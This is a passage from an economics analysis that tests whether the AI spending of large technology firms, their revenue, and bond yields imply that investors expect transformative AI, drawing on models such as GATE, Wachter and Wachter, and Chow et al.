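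The observed share of GWP is about 0.35 per cent ($381 billion out of about $110 trillion), or 0.38 per cent with xAI and the specialist clouds included. If the five companies' spending doubled every year and the world economy did not grow, the share would reach GATE's 24 per cent around 2031. GATE's prediction that large spending would come before large revenue was correct.

The strict revenue rule doesn't predict this spending, because it would have limited AI companies to the $18 billion they earned in 2025. A looser version, in which spending is a fixed multiple of revenue, also fails for the industry as a whole. Revenue grew about fivefold from 2025 to 2026 while capital expenditure doubled, so the ratio of spending to revenue fell from about 22 to about 8. Counting all of Microsoft's AI revenue would lower the 2026 ratio to 6.

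Companies with a ratio above 1 aren't necessarily losing money, because chips last for several years. Suppose a company doubles its purchases every year, loses 30 per cent of its stock a year to depreciation and needs a return of 6 per cent. Its stock is about 1.54 times its latest year's purchases. To cover depreciation and the return, a user cost of 36 per cent, the stock has to earn 0.55 times those purchases. The company can therefore spend about 1.8 times its revenue and still break even, before paying for electricity and staff. If chips last six years, as Alphabet assumes in its accounts, it can spend about 2.6 times its revenue.

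Comparing all AI spending with the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is also unfair, because the two companies use only a fraction of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had at most a fifth of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A fifth of that year's capital expenditure is $76 billion, about 4.3 times their revenue. If their share grew by a third in 2026, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.2. These ratios are rough and probably too low, because fast-growing companies take a larger share of new capacity than of old. But they suggest that by 2026 the two companies' revenue was catching up with what others had spent on building capacity for them.

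The revenue rule fits OpenAI better than the other developer. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, in each case about 1.2 times its August run rate. A constant k fits both years well, but two data points are very little evidence.

Anthropic's k fell by about two-thirds in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic links the increase to having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It spent less on compute than it earned, as the strict rule requires, but only because revenue beat the forecast it had used to set its budget.

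This pattern later became less extreme. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, which leaves $9.9 billion of the nine-month total for the third quarter. Compute spending rose about 77 per cent from the second quarter to the third, while revenue rose 47 per cent.

These figures also give a new estimate of the revenue elasticity, b. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 13 times as much revenue as in the same period a year earlier and spent 4.3 times as much on compute. At GATE's rate of efficiency growth, effective compute rose about 11-fold, which implies a b of 1.06. The same calculation from the second quarter to the third gives 0.47. This second estimate is somewhat too low, because some of the extra spending covered higher prices. Still, an elasticity that halves when the period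 changes can't be a stable property of the technology, so forecasters should not put Anthropic's yearly figure into the reinvestment formula.

Trend rules come out best in the table, but the comparison favours them because they start from last year's actual spending, whereas GATE calculates the level without that starting point. The 70 per cent rate is Epoch AI's description of recent growth, so a forecaster could have known it only after the boom had begun. At the end of 2023 the trend in total capital expenditure was flat, and anyone who extended it missed the whole increase. Davidson's wake-up correctly has spending rise suddenly after impressive demonstrations, but even the fastest growth in computing spending that he thought likely was about 50 per cent a year.

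### Money from older businesses

The five companies could spend ahead of AI revenue because most of them had other income. Over the twelve months to September 2026, Fitzgerald's four companies still took in $62 billion more from their operations than they spent on capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The companies that took in less than they spent have covered the gap by borrowing and selling shares.

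This suggests a fourth rule, in which a company spends what its whole business earns. This rule fits the level of spending far better than one based on AI revenue, but it doesn't explain the timing. These companies were also very profitable in 2022 and 2023, when their combined spending was flat, so they must have changed their minds about what the money could earn in AI. The rule also implies that growth in spending should slow sharply in 2027, because the cash has nearly run out, but the companies' plans don't show such a slowdown.

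### Signed contracts

Cloud companies can reply that they are building for customers who have already signed contracts. By March 2026, Microsoft's customers had committed to $627 billion of future purchases, about twice as much as a year earlier. Oracle's customers had committed to $553 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier. By this argument, the companies do follow a revenue rule, but one based on contracted rather than past revenue.

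Customer contracts explain part of Oracle's and Microsoft's spending, but Meta is spending ahead of returns without such contracts. It has no comparable cloud business, yet its capital expenditure grew by 84 per cent in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 implies another 87 per cent. Amazon has the largest cloud business, but its capital expenditure grew more slowly in both years. Meta told investors in October that Muse, its AI model, is expensive to run and will be profitable once its revenue reaches scale.

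Many of the contracts also depend on the buyer's forecast of future demand. A cloud company that builds for Anthropic, for example, is relying on Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. At least $269 billion of that will go to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Its own customers mostly pay for what they use, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue.

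That guess looks modest in the short run, because about $70 billion of the commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, roughly what Anthropic would earn if its revenue stopped growing. The risk grows once suppliers deliver the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute deals will then cost an average of $103 billion a year, about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

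### Supply limits

Spending may also be lower than investors want because no more compute is available to buy. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion after other firms delivered capacity late. Anthropic says in its filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term capacity that it describes as much more expensive than its long-term deals.

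If supply is limiting spending, the low share of GWP doesn't prove that investors lack foresight, and the revenue rule's overestimate for 2026 may partly reflect a chip shortage. But shortages can also raise spending by pushing up prices. When Meta increased its spending forecast by $10 billion in April 2026, it gave higher component prices as the main reason, which means much of the increase was not for extra computing power.

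Prices also give a rough idea of unmet demand. GATE's formula implies that raising yearly spending on chips from $200 billion to $12.5 trillion would make the average chip about 18 times as expensive. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. The true shortage is probably worse than that rise suggests, because long contracts hold many prices down and suppliers can make buyers queue instead of raising prices. But it would have to be vastly worse for supply limits alone to be keeping investors from spending as much as GATE's planner.

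## What spending and prices reveal about investors' beliefs

Companies spend far less on AI than GATE's planner would, but they would not spend what they do without expecting a return. The user cost of capital gives the smallest return that justifies a purchase. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI investors require 15 per cent a year and that AI equipment loses 25 per cent of its value a year, in line with a useful life of four years. A dollar of AI capital must then earn 40 cents a year. For the $755 billion forecast for the five largest American spenders in 2026, that comes to:

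**$755 billion × (0.15 + 0.25) = $302 billion a year**

Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five firms had $620 billion of capital before the boom. Their spending figures imply a stock of about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2026 and $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027. The capital added since the boom began would have to earn about $320 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $620 billion a year by the end of 2027, after electricity and staff costs. This required income falls as equipment wears out and rises with each year's purchases.

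OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's AI business will take in about $127 billion in 2026, before subtracting running costs. Better-targeted advertising at Meta and Google fills part of the gap between AI income and spending, but nobody reports how much. Investors must therefore expect AI income to multiply several times within a few years. That is a demanding expectation, though OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about fivefold in 2026 alone. Investors can hold it without expecting full automation.

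### Does the spending need AGI?

The venture investor David Cahn raised this problem in 2024 as AI's "$600B question". He doubled Nvidia's expected yearly sales to include the rest of the cost of each data centre, which gave $300 billion, then doubled that to leave a 50 per cent margin for the companies that sell AI services. The $302 billion is based on two and a half times as much spending, but doubling it for the same margin gives almost exactly his figure. This is because Cahn required one year's revenue to cover the whole purchase, while user cost spreads the purchase over the life of the equipment.

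A year later, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, Cahn argued that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres that companies were by then discussing. He imagined two probabilities of AGI, one implied by data-centre spending and the other by scientists' reasoning, and thought they were moving apart.

Wachter and Wachter use a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, but cite a calculation by Van Nieuwerburgh as high as $40 billion. At those prices, 250 gigawatts would cost between $3.1 trillion and $10 trillion and would have to earn between $1.25 trillion and $4 trillion a year. One reader of Cahn's essay replied that AI agents well short of AGI could produce gains in the trillions. A 3 per cent rise in world output, for example, is worth $3.3 trillion a year. AI companies would collect only part of this, which might cover the revenue needed at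 the lower price but not at the higher one. Cahn's claim is therefore too strong unless data centres cost close to $40 billion per gigawatt.

Some of his evidence is also out of date. When he wrote that progress in new models had tapered off, OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $12 billion and Anthropic's was about $5 billion. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's had more than tripled and Anthropic's had grown about thirteenfold.

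Spending alone is also not enough to calculate Cahn's implied probability, because the same investment can break even at different probabilities of AGI, depending on how much it would earn if AGI arrived. Suppose a $100 billion data centre needs to earn $40 billion a year and would earn $25 billion without AGI. If it would earn $100 billion with AGI, the owner breaks even when the chance of AGI is 20 per cent. If it would earn $325 billion, a 5 per cent chance is enough.

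### The productivity gain implied by spending

Wachter and Wachter avoid guessing at AGI's profits. They ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to break even. In their model, the AI sector's output depends on its productivity, z, and its capital, K:

**output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)**

Firms add capital until the last dollar's worth earns only its user cost. If productivity doubles, they want twice as much capital, because with that amount each unit earns what it did before. The capital firms want therefore grows as much as productivity does, whatever the required return is, as long as that return hasn't changed.

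The calculation has four steps:

1. In 2022 the five firms spent $155 billion. If this only replaced worn-out capital, at 25 per cent a year, they owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of it.
2. Spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion. Three-quarters of this consists of forecasts and estimates for 2026 and 2027.
3. If productivity has risen M-fold, firms replace a quarter of the old stock and expand it M-fold in the first year. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new stock. So 2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (M − 1) + 0.75M].
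4. Solving for M gives (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75, or about 2.69.

By this calculation, managers believe that AI-sector productivity has risen about 2.7-fold. If the firms spend no more in 2027 than in 2026, the estimate falls to 2.4. If half of the original $155 billion went to warehouses and other projects unrelated to AI, and that spending has not changed since, the same calculation for the rest gives 4.4.

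The model's timing of spending is also wrong. Firms in the model spend about $1.2 trillion in the first year and $417 billion in each of the next three, but actual spending started low and rose. Later purchases have less time to wear out, so the stock at the end of 2027 would be about 3.5 times the original, not 2.7 times. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that late spending makes their estimate too low.

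Repeating the calculation for each firm, as if it expected to be the only survivor, implies a gain of 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle's figure is high mainly because Oracle started with so little capital, so it is probably better evidence about a company entering a new business than about AI.

### How a chance of further gains raises investment

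Firms have to order capital before they know how productive it will be. If they see a probability p of another gain next year, the expected earnings of their capital rise by a factor that Wachter and Wachter call the boom option value:

**Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p × e^((1−α)ξ)**

Here α is capital's share of output, one-third, and ξ is the logarithm of the gain, 0.99 for a 2.69-fold rise. If the gain arrives, capital already in place earns e^0.66, or 1.93 times as much. If it doesn't, earnings stay the same. With an even chance of each, expected earnings are 1.47 times as high.

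Firms respond by adding capital until its expected return falls back to the user cost. That takes 78 per cent more capital (1.47^1.5 times as much). Wachter and Wachter assume an even chance of a further gain from 2028. The capital stock firms want then jumps from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion, and they spend $1.7 trillion that year, before anyone knows whether the gain will come. If it doesn't, they cut spending to $741 billion the next year.

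Firms here invest with foresight, but they look only one year ahead, because in the simple version of the model they can change their capital every year at no extra cost. When expansion takes time, the chance of gains in later years also affects today's spending.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The even chance applies twice, once to gains arriving in 2029 and once to gains arriving in 2030, which produces three scenarios. The growth figures include only AI's contribution, which comes on top of roughly 19 per cent ordinary growth over the seven years from 2024.

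| Scenario | Further gains | Probability | Added to GDP | AI's share of output | Later AI investment (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

(The paper's introduction gives about 40 per cent growth for the last scenario, but its results, abstract and conclusion all give 58.)

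The scenarios add about 26 per cent to GDP on average, weighted by their probabilities. Even the moderate scenario is far above estimates that economists build up task by task, such as Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over ten years. But the "singularity" scenario has a misleading name, because GATE's world economy, growing at its 2027 rate of 23 per cent, would match the scenario's seven years of added growth in a little over two years.

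Wachter and Wachter assume the probabilities rather than infer them from spending. They chose 50 per cent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and the two years to fit industry forecasts. They use investment data only to determine the size of each gain.

They use share prices for the years after 2030. They take a required return of about 8 per cent, subtract the American stock market's 1 per cent dividend yield, and conclude that investors expect dividends to grow by 7 per cent a year. A 4 per cent yearly chance of another 2.69-fold gain would produce that growth. This step is weak because it attributes all of the market's growth to AI and ignores share buybacks. If total payouts were 3 per cent and ordinary growth accounted for 2 percentage points, the yearly chance would fall to about 2 per cent.

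### A gain already made, or one still expected

Wachter and Wachter treat all spending from 2024 to 2027 as a response to a gain that has already happened. Firms in their model don't see the later gains coming until 2028, an assumption they call "admittedly unrealistic". On their reading, then, none of the spending reflects foresight of full automation.

Their own equations allow other readings. The table shows three sets of beliefs that would make firms want the same 2.69-fold increase in capital.

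| What firms have believed since 2024 | Gain already made | Possible further gain |
|---|---|---|
| No further gain is coming | 2.7-fold | none |
| There is an even chance each year of another gain of the same size | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Nothing has changed yet, but there is an even chance each year that it will | none | 4.9-fold |

Firms in the first row react to what AI can already do, as in a reinvestment rule or Davidson's wake-up, while those in the last row act entirely on foresight. Total spending can't distinguish them, so a forecaster needs other evidence, such as how quickly companies cut their budgets when a new model disappoints.

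A bubble or a race between firms would inflate all these figures. If managers are too optimistic, the calculation reflects their optimism. If competition makes firms invest 1.5 times the efficient amount, as the BIS model of the AI race estimates, the gain in the first row falls to about 1.9-fold. Wachter and Wachter discuss both problems, and point out that cautious managers or firms protecting a monopoly would invest too little, which would make the true gain larger than calculated.

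All of these beliefs are far more modest than the future that AI executives describe. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers producing $175,000 each, or $52 trillion a year. That is about 22 times what the AI sector would produce in 2027 after the first gain. If companies firmly expected this within a few years and could get the chips and the money, they would be spending much more.

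### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Interest rates offer a second test, and one that doesn't depend on the motives of five companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether it goes well or badly. Expected growth raises the rate through the Ramsey rule. A risk of extinction raises it too, because people who expect to be dead have little reason to save:

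**interest rate = β + η × consumption growth + yearly risk of extinction**

They define AI that goes well as AI that raises world growth above 30 per cent a year, so the predicted effect is very large.

Economists had often found only a weak link between growth and real interest rates, or even a negative one. Chow and colleagues blame poor measurement, because a real rate depends on expected inflation, which nobody observes directly. They use two better measures. The first is the yield on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. In all four countries, higher yields were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The second measure combines ordinary bond yields with professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries over about 30 years, and gives similar results.

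The paper acknowledges that its comparison across four countries shows only a correlation and that the observations overlap. A 20-year period starting in 1999 shares 19 years with one starting in 2000, so a few decades of data contain very few independent cases. The paper therefore also compares changes in growth forecasts with changes in interest rates, and examines how interest rates respond to bursts of valuable patents. These tests support a link at ordinary growth rates, but extending it to 30 per cent growth relies on theory.

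In their original post, from January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

### What current yields can rule out

Real rates have since risen a long way. The yield on 30-year TIPS, American government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, reached a low of −0.44 per cent in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that an auction in August 2026 produced a yield of 2.973 per cent, the highest since October 2001. Ten-year TIPS sold at a yield of 2.50 per cent in July, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026).

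How much of this could be AI? Suppose there is a probability q that, before a bond matures, AI either kills everyone or makes people so rich that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to them. The bond is then worthless to its owner in a fraction q of possible futures, so it loses that fraction of its price today. Spread over n years, its yield rises by:

**rise in yearly yield = −ln(1 − q) / n**

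| Chance before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield (points) | Rise in 30-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

A substantial chance of transformative AI therefore raises the 30-year yield by surprisingly little. If the yield would be 2 per cent without AI, the August figure implies a chance of about 25 per cent over 30 years. If it would be 1 per cent, the implied chance is 45 per cent, and if it would be 3 per cent, the implied chance is zero. Nobody knows what the yield would be without AI to within a percentage point. Thirty-year TIPS yielded as much as 4.40 per cent between 1998 and 2001, when probably few investors were thinking about AGI.

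The ten-year yield is more informative. Even if the yield would be zero without AI, 2.50 per cent is consistent with at most about a 22 per cent chance of a boom within the decade. Under GATE's default settings, ten years of 20 per cent growth would push the yield above 30 per cent. So if the theory is right, bond investors as a group don't expect GATE's boom, though some may give it a modest probability.

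The recent rise also has other explanations. Tipswatch attributes the 2026 increase mostly to a jump in inflation. AI may have contributed without changing anyone's view of the distant future, because the companies building data centres compete with other borrowers for savings. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that large technology companies' bond sales had an effect similar to increasing the supply of long-term government bonds by more than 10 per cent. A Reuters columnist writes that investors also expect a long rise in productivity, which would be closer to the effect that Chow and colleagues describe.

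### How risk hides expected growth

Yields could also stay low even if investors expect fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI gives people ten times as much of what they already buy, an extra dollar loses most of its value to them. But if it gives them new things worth buying, such as a treatment for ageing, they may want to keep saving for those.

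Risk works in the same direction. Wachter and Wachter calculate interest rates for a household that knows AI gains may come but doesn't know when. The prospect of being richer makes the household want to save less, but it also saves as a precaution, because a safe dollar is most useful if the gains never arrive. The table compares an economy without AI with one in which the AI sector produces nearly all output. Risk aversion measures how strongly the household dislikes uncertain consumption.

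| Risk aversion | Safe rate without AI | Safe rate with AI | Rise in safe rate (points) | Rise in extra return on shares (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.08 | 3.59 |

At a risk aversion of 3, the value Wachter and Wachter emphasise, precautionary saving cancels nearly three-quarters of the rise in the safe rate that occurs at a risk aversion of 1. Expected long-run growth of about 7 per cent a year then adds only half a point to the safe rate. Most of the effect appears in the equity premium, the extra return that shareholders demand for bearing risk. A three-point rise in that premium would increase the user cost of AI capital from 40 cents to about 43, so risk raises AI companies' financing costs even when government bond yields hardly change.

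Falling government debt could hide some of the remaining half point. If AI raised growth by 2 points a year, American public debt would fall from about 120 per cent of GDP to 65 per cent over 30 years. Lenders would worry less about default, which Wachter and Wachter think could lower yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points. A movement this small is hard to detect in a year when inflation alone can move yields further.

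### What happens when new models come out

Daily prices let researchers compare yields before and after AI news, so they don't need to know where yields would be without AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell on both ordinary bonds and inflation-protected ones (TIPS). The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

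They then divided the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier around the release, as it did for 17 of them, or later, as it did for the other 13. The fall in yields came mainly from the first group and was statistically significant only there. So investors seem to respond to news of faster AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predict.

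In the standard model, these movements would mean that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or boundless wealth by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. It is hard to believe that investors lowered either expectation that much because AI improved, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions restrictive.

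The finding holds in most of their checks, including dropping any single release and comparing the releases with the dates of central-bank meetings and inflation figures. But 30 events is a small sample, and the effect for the six-week period is no longer significant in one of their two main tests once they allow for having examined many maturities.

The most promising explanation is that the people who buy safe bonds differ from the people who will own AI. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model of this kind, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints his summary. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, yet the safe rate falls to nearly zero and the equity premium rises from 6 to over 20 per cent. Andrews and Farboodi explain that workers without AI shares expect their wages to lose value, so they will pay more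 for a safe asset even while total consumption rises sharply.

Two other explanations are also consistent with rising growth expectations. AI's gains may go to wealthy households, which save much of them, or faster growth may make government debt safer. The second fits the data less well, because the price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases.

Professionals also disagree about how AI will affect real interest rates. The bond manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, thinks AI may lower them in the medium term, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicts that it will raise them for a considerable time. Yields, whether low or high, are therefore poor evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI.

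### Saving for a share of AI

In an earlier model, Maresca reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that when transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labour, and that richer households get control of more of it:

**a household's share of AI labour ∝ (its wealth / average wealth)^λ**

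When λ is 1, a household that is 10 per cent richer than another when AI arrives controls 10 per cent more AI labour. A higher λ brings the outcome closer to winner-takes-all. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less.

This gives people a reason to save beyond the ordinary return. GATE starts with $450 trillion of ordinary capital, and workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so at λ = 1 each dollar of capital would bring its owner about 11 cents a year in former wages. If that income is worth ten times its yearly amount, and AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in a given year, the prospect adds 5 to 6 cents a year to the return on each dollar saved.

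Everyone therefore saves more, and because everyone does, nobody's share increases. The extra capital lowers the return on machines and buildings, but owners accept this because their capital also gives them a claim on AI. A bond carries no such claim in the model, so borrowers have to offer lenders one-year interest rates of between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without the competition.

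American interest rates in 2026 were far below that. Even the nominal 30-year yield, which includes compensation for inflation, peaked at 5.27 per cent in the summer, according to DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026). The most likely reason is that most savers don't share the beliefs assumed in the model. Maresca takes his arrival dates from Cotra and Metaculus, and warns that ordinary households probably expect much less. He also makes the strong assumption that the supply of AI labour is fixed, when in reality investors can add to it by building more data centres.

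If some investors think this way, estimates of the productivity they expect will be too high when based on their spending. They would buy AI capital that earned less than 40 cents on the dollar, because they value ownership itself. GATE leaves out this motive because its planner treats all households as one, so it makes no difference who owns the machines.

Share prices raise a similar problem. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which an AI system wrote apart from the preface, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their income. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI halves a buyer's other income, and a share will be worth $300 if that happens and $80 if it doesn't. The share's average payoff is $102. But with GATE's η, a dollar is worth 2.7 times as much to someone whose income has halved, so the buyer should be willing to give up a guaranteed payment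 of about $131 for the share. A company whose shares are priced this way can raise money for data centres cheaply, even if its shareholders don't expect high profits on average.
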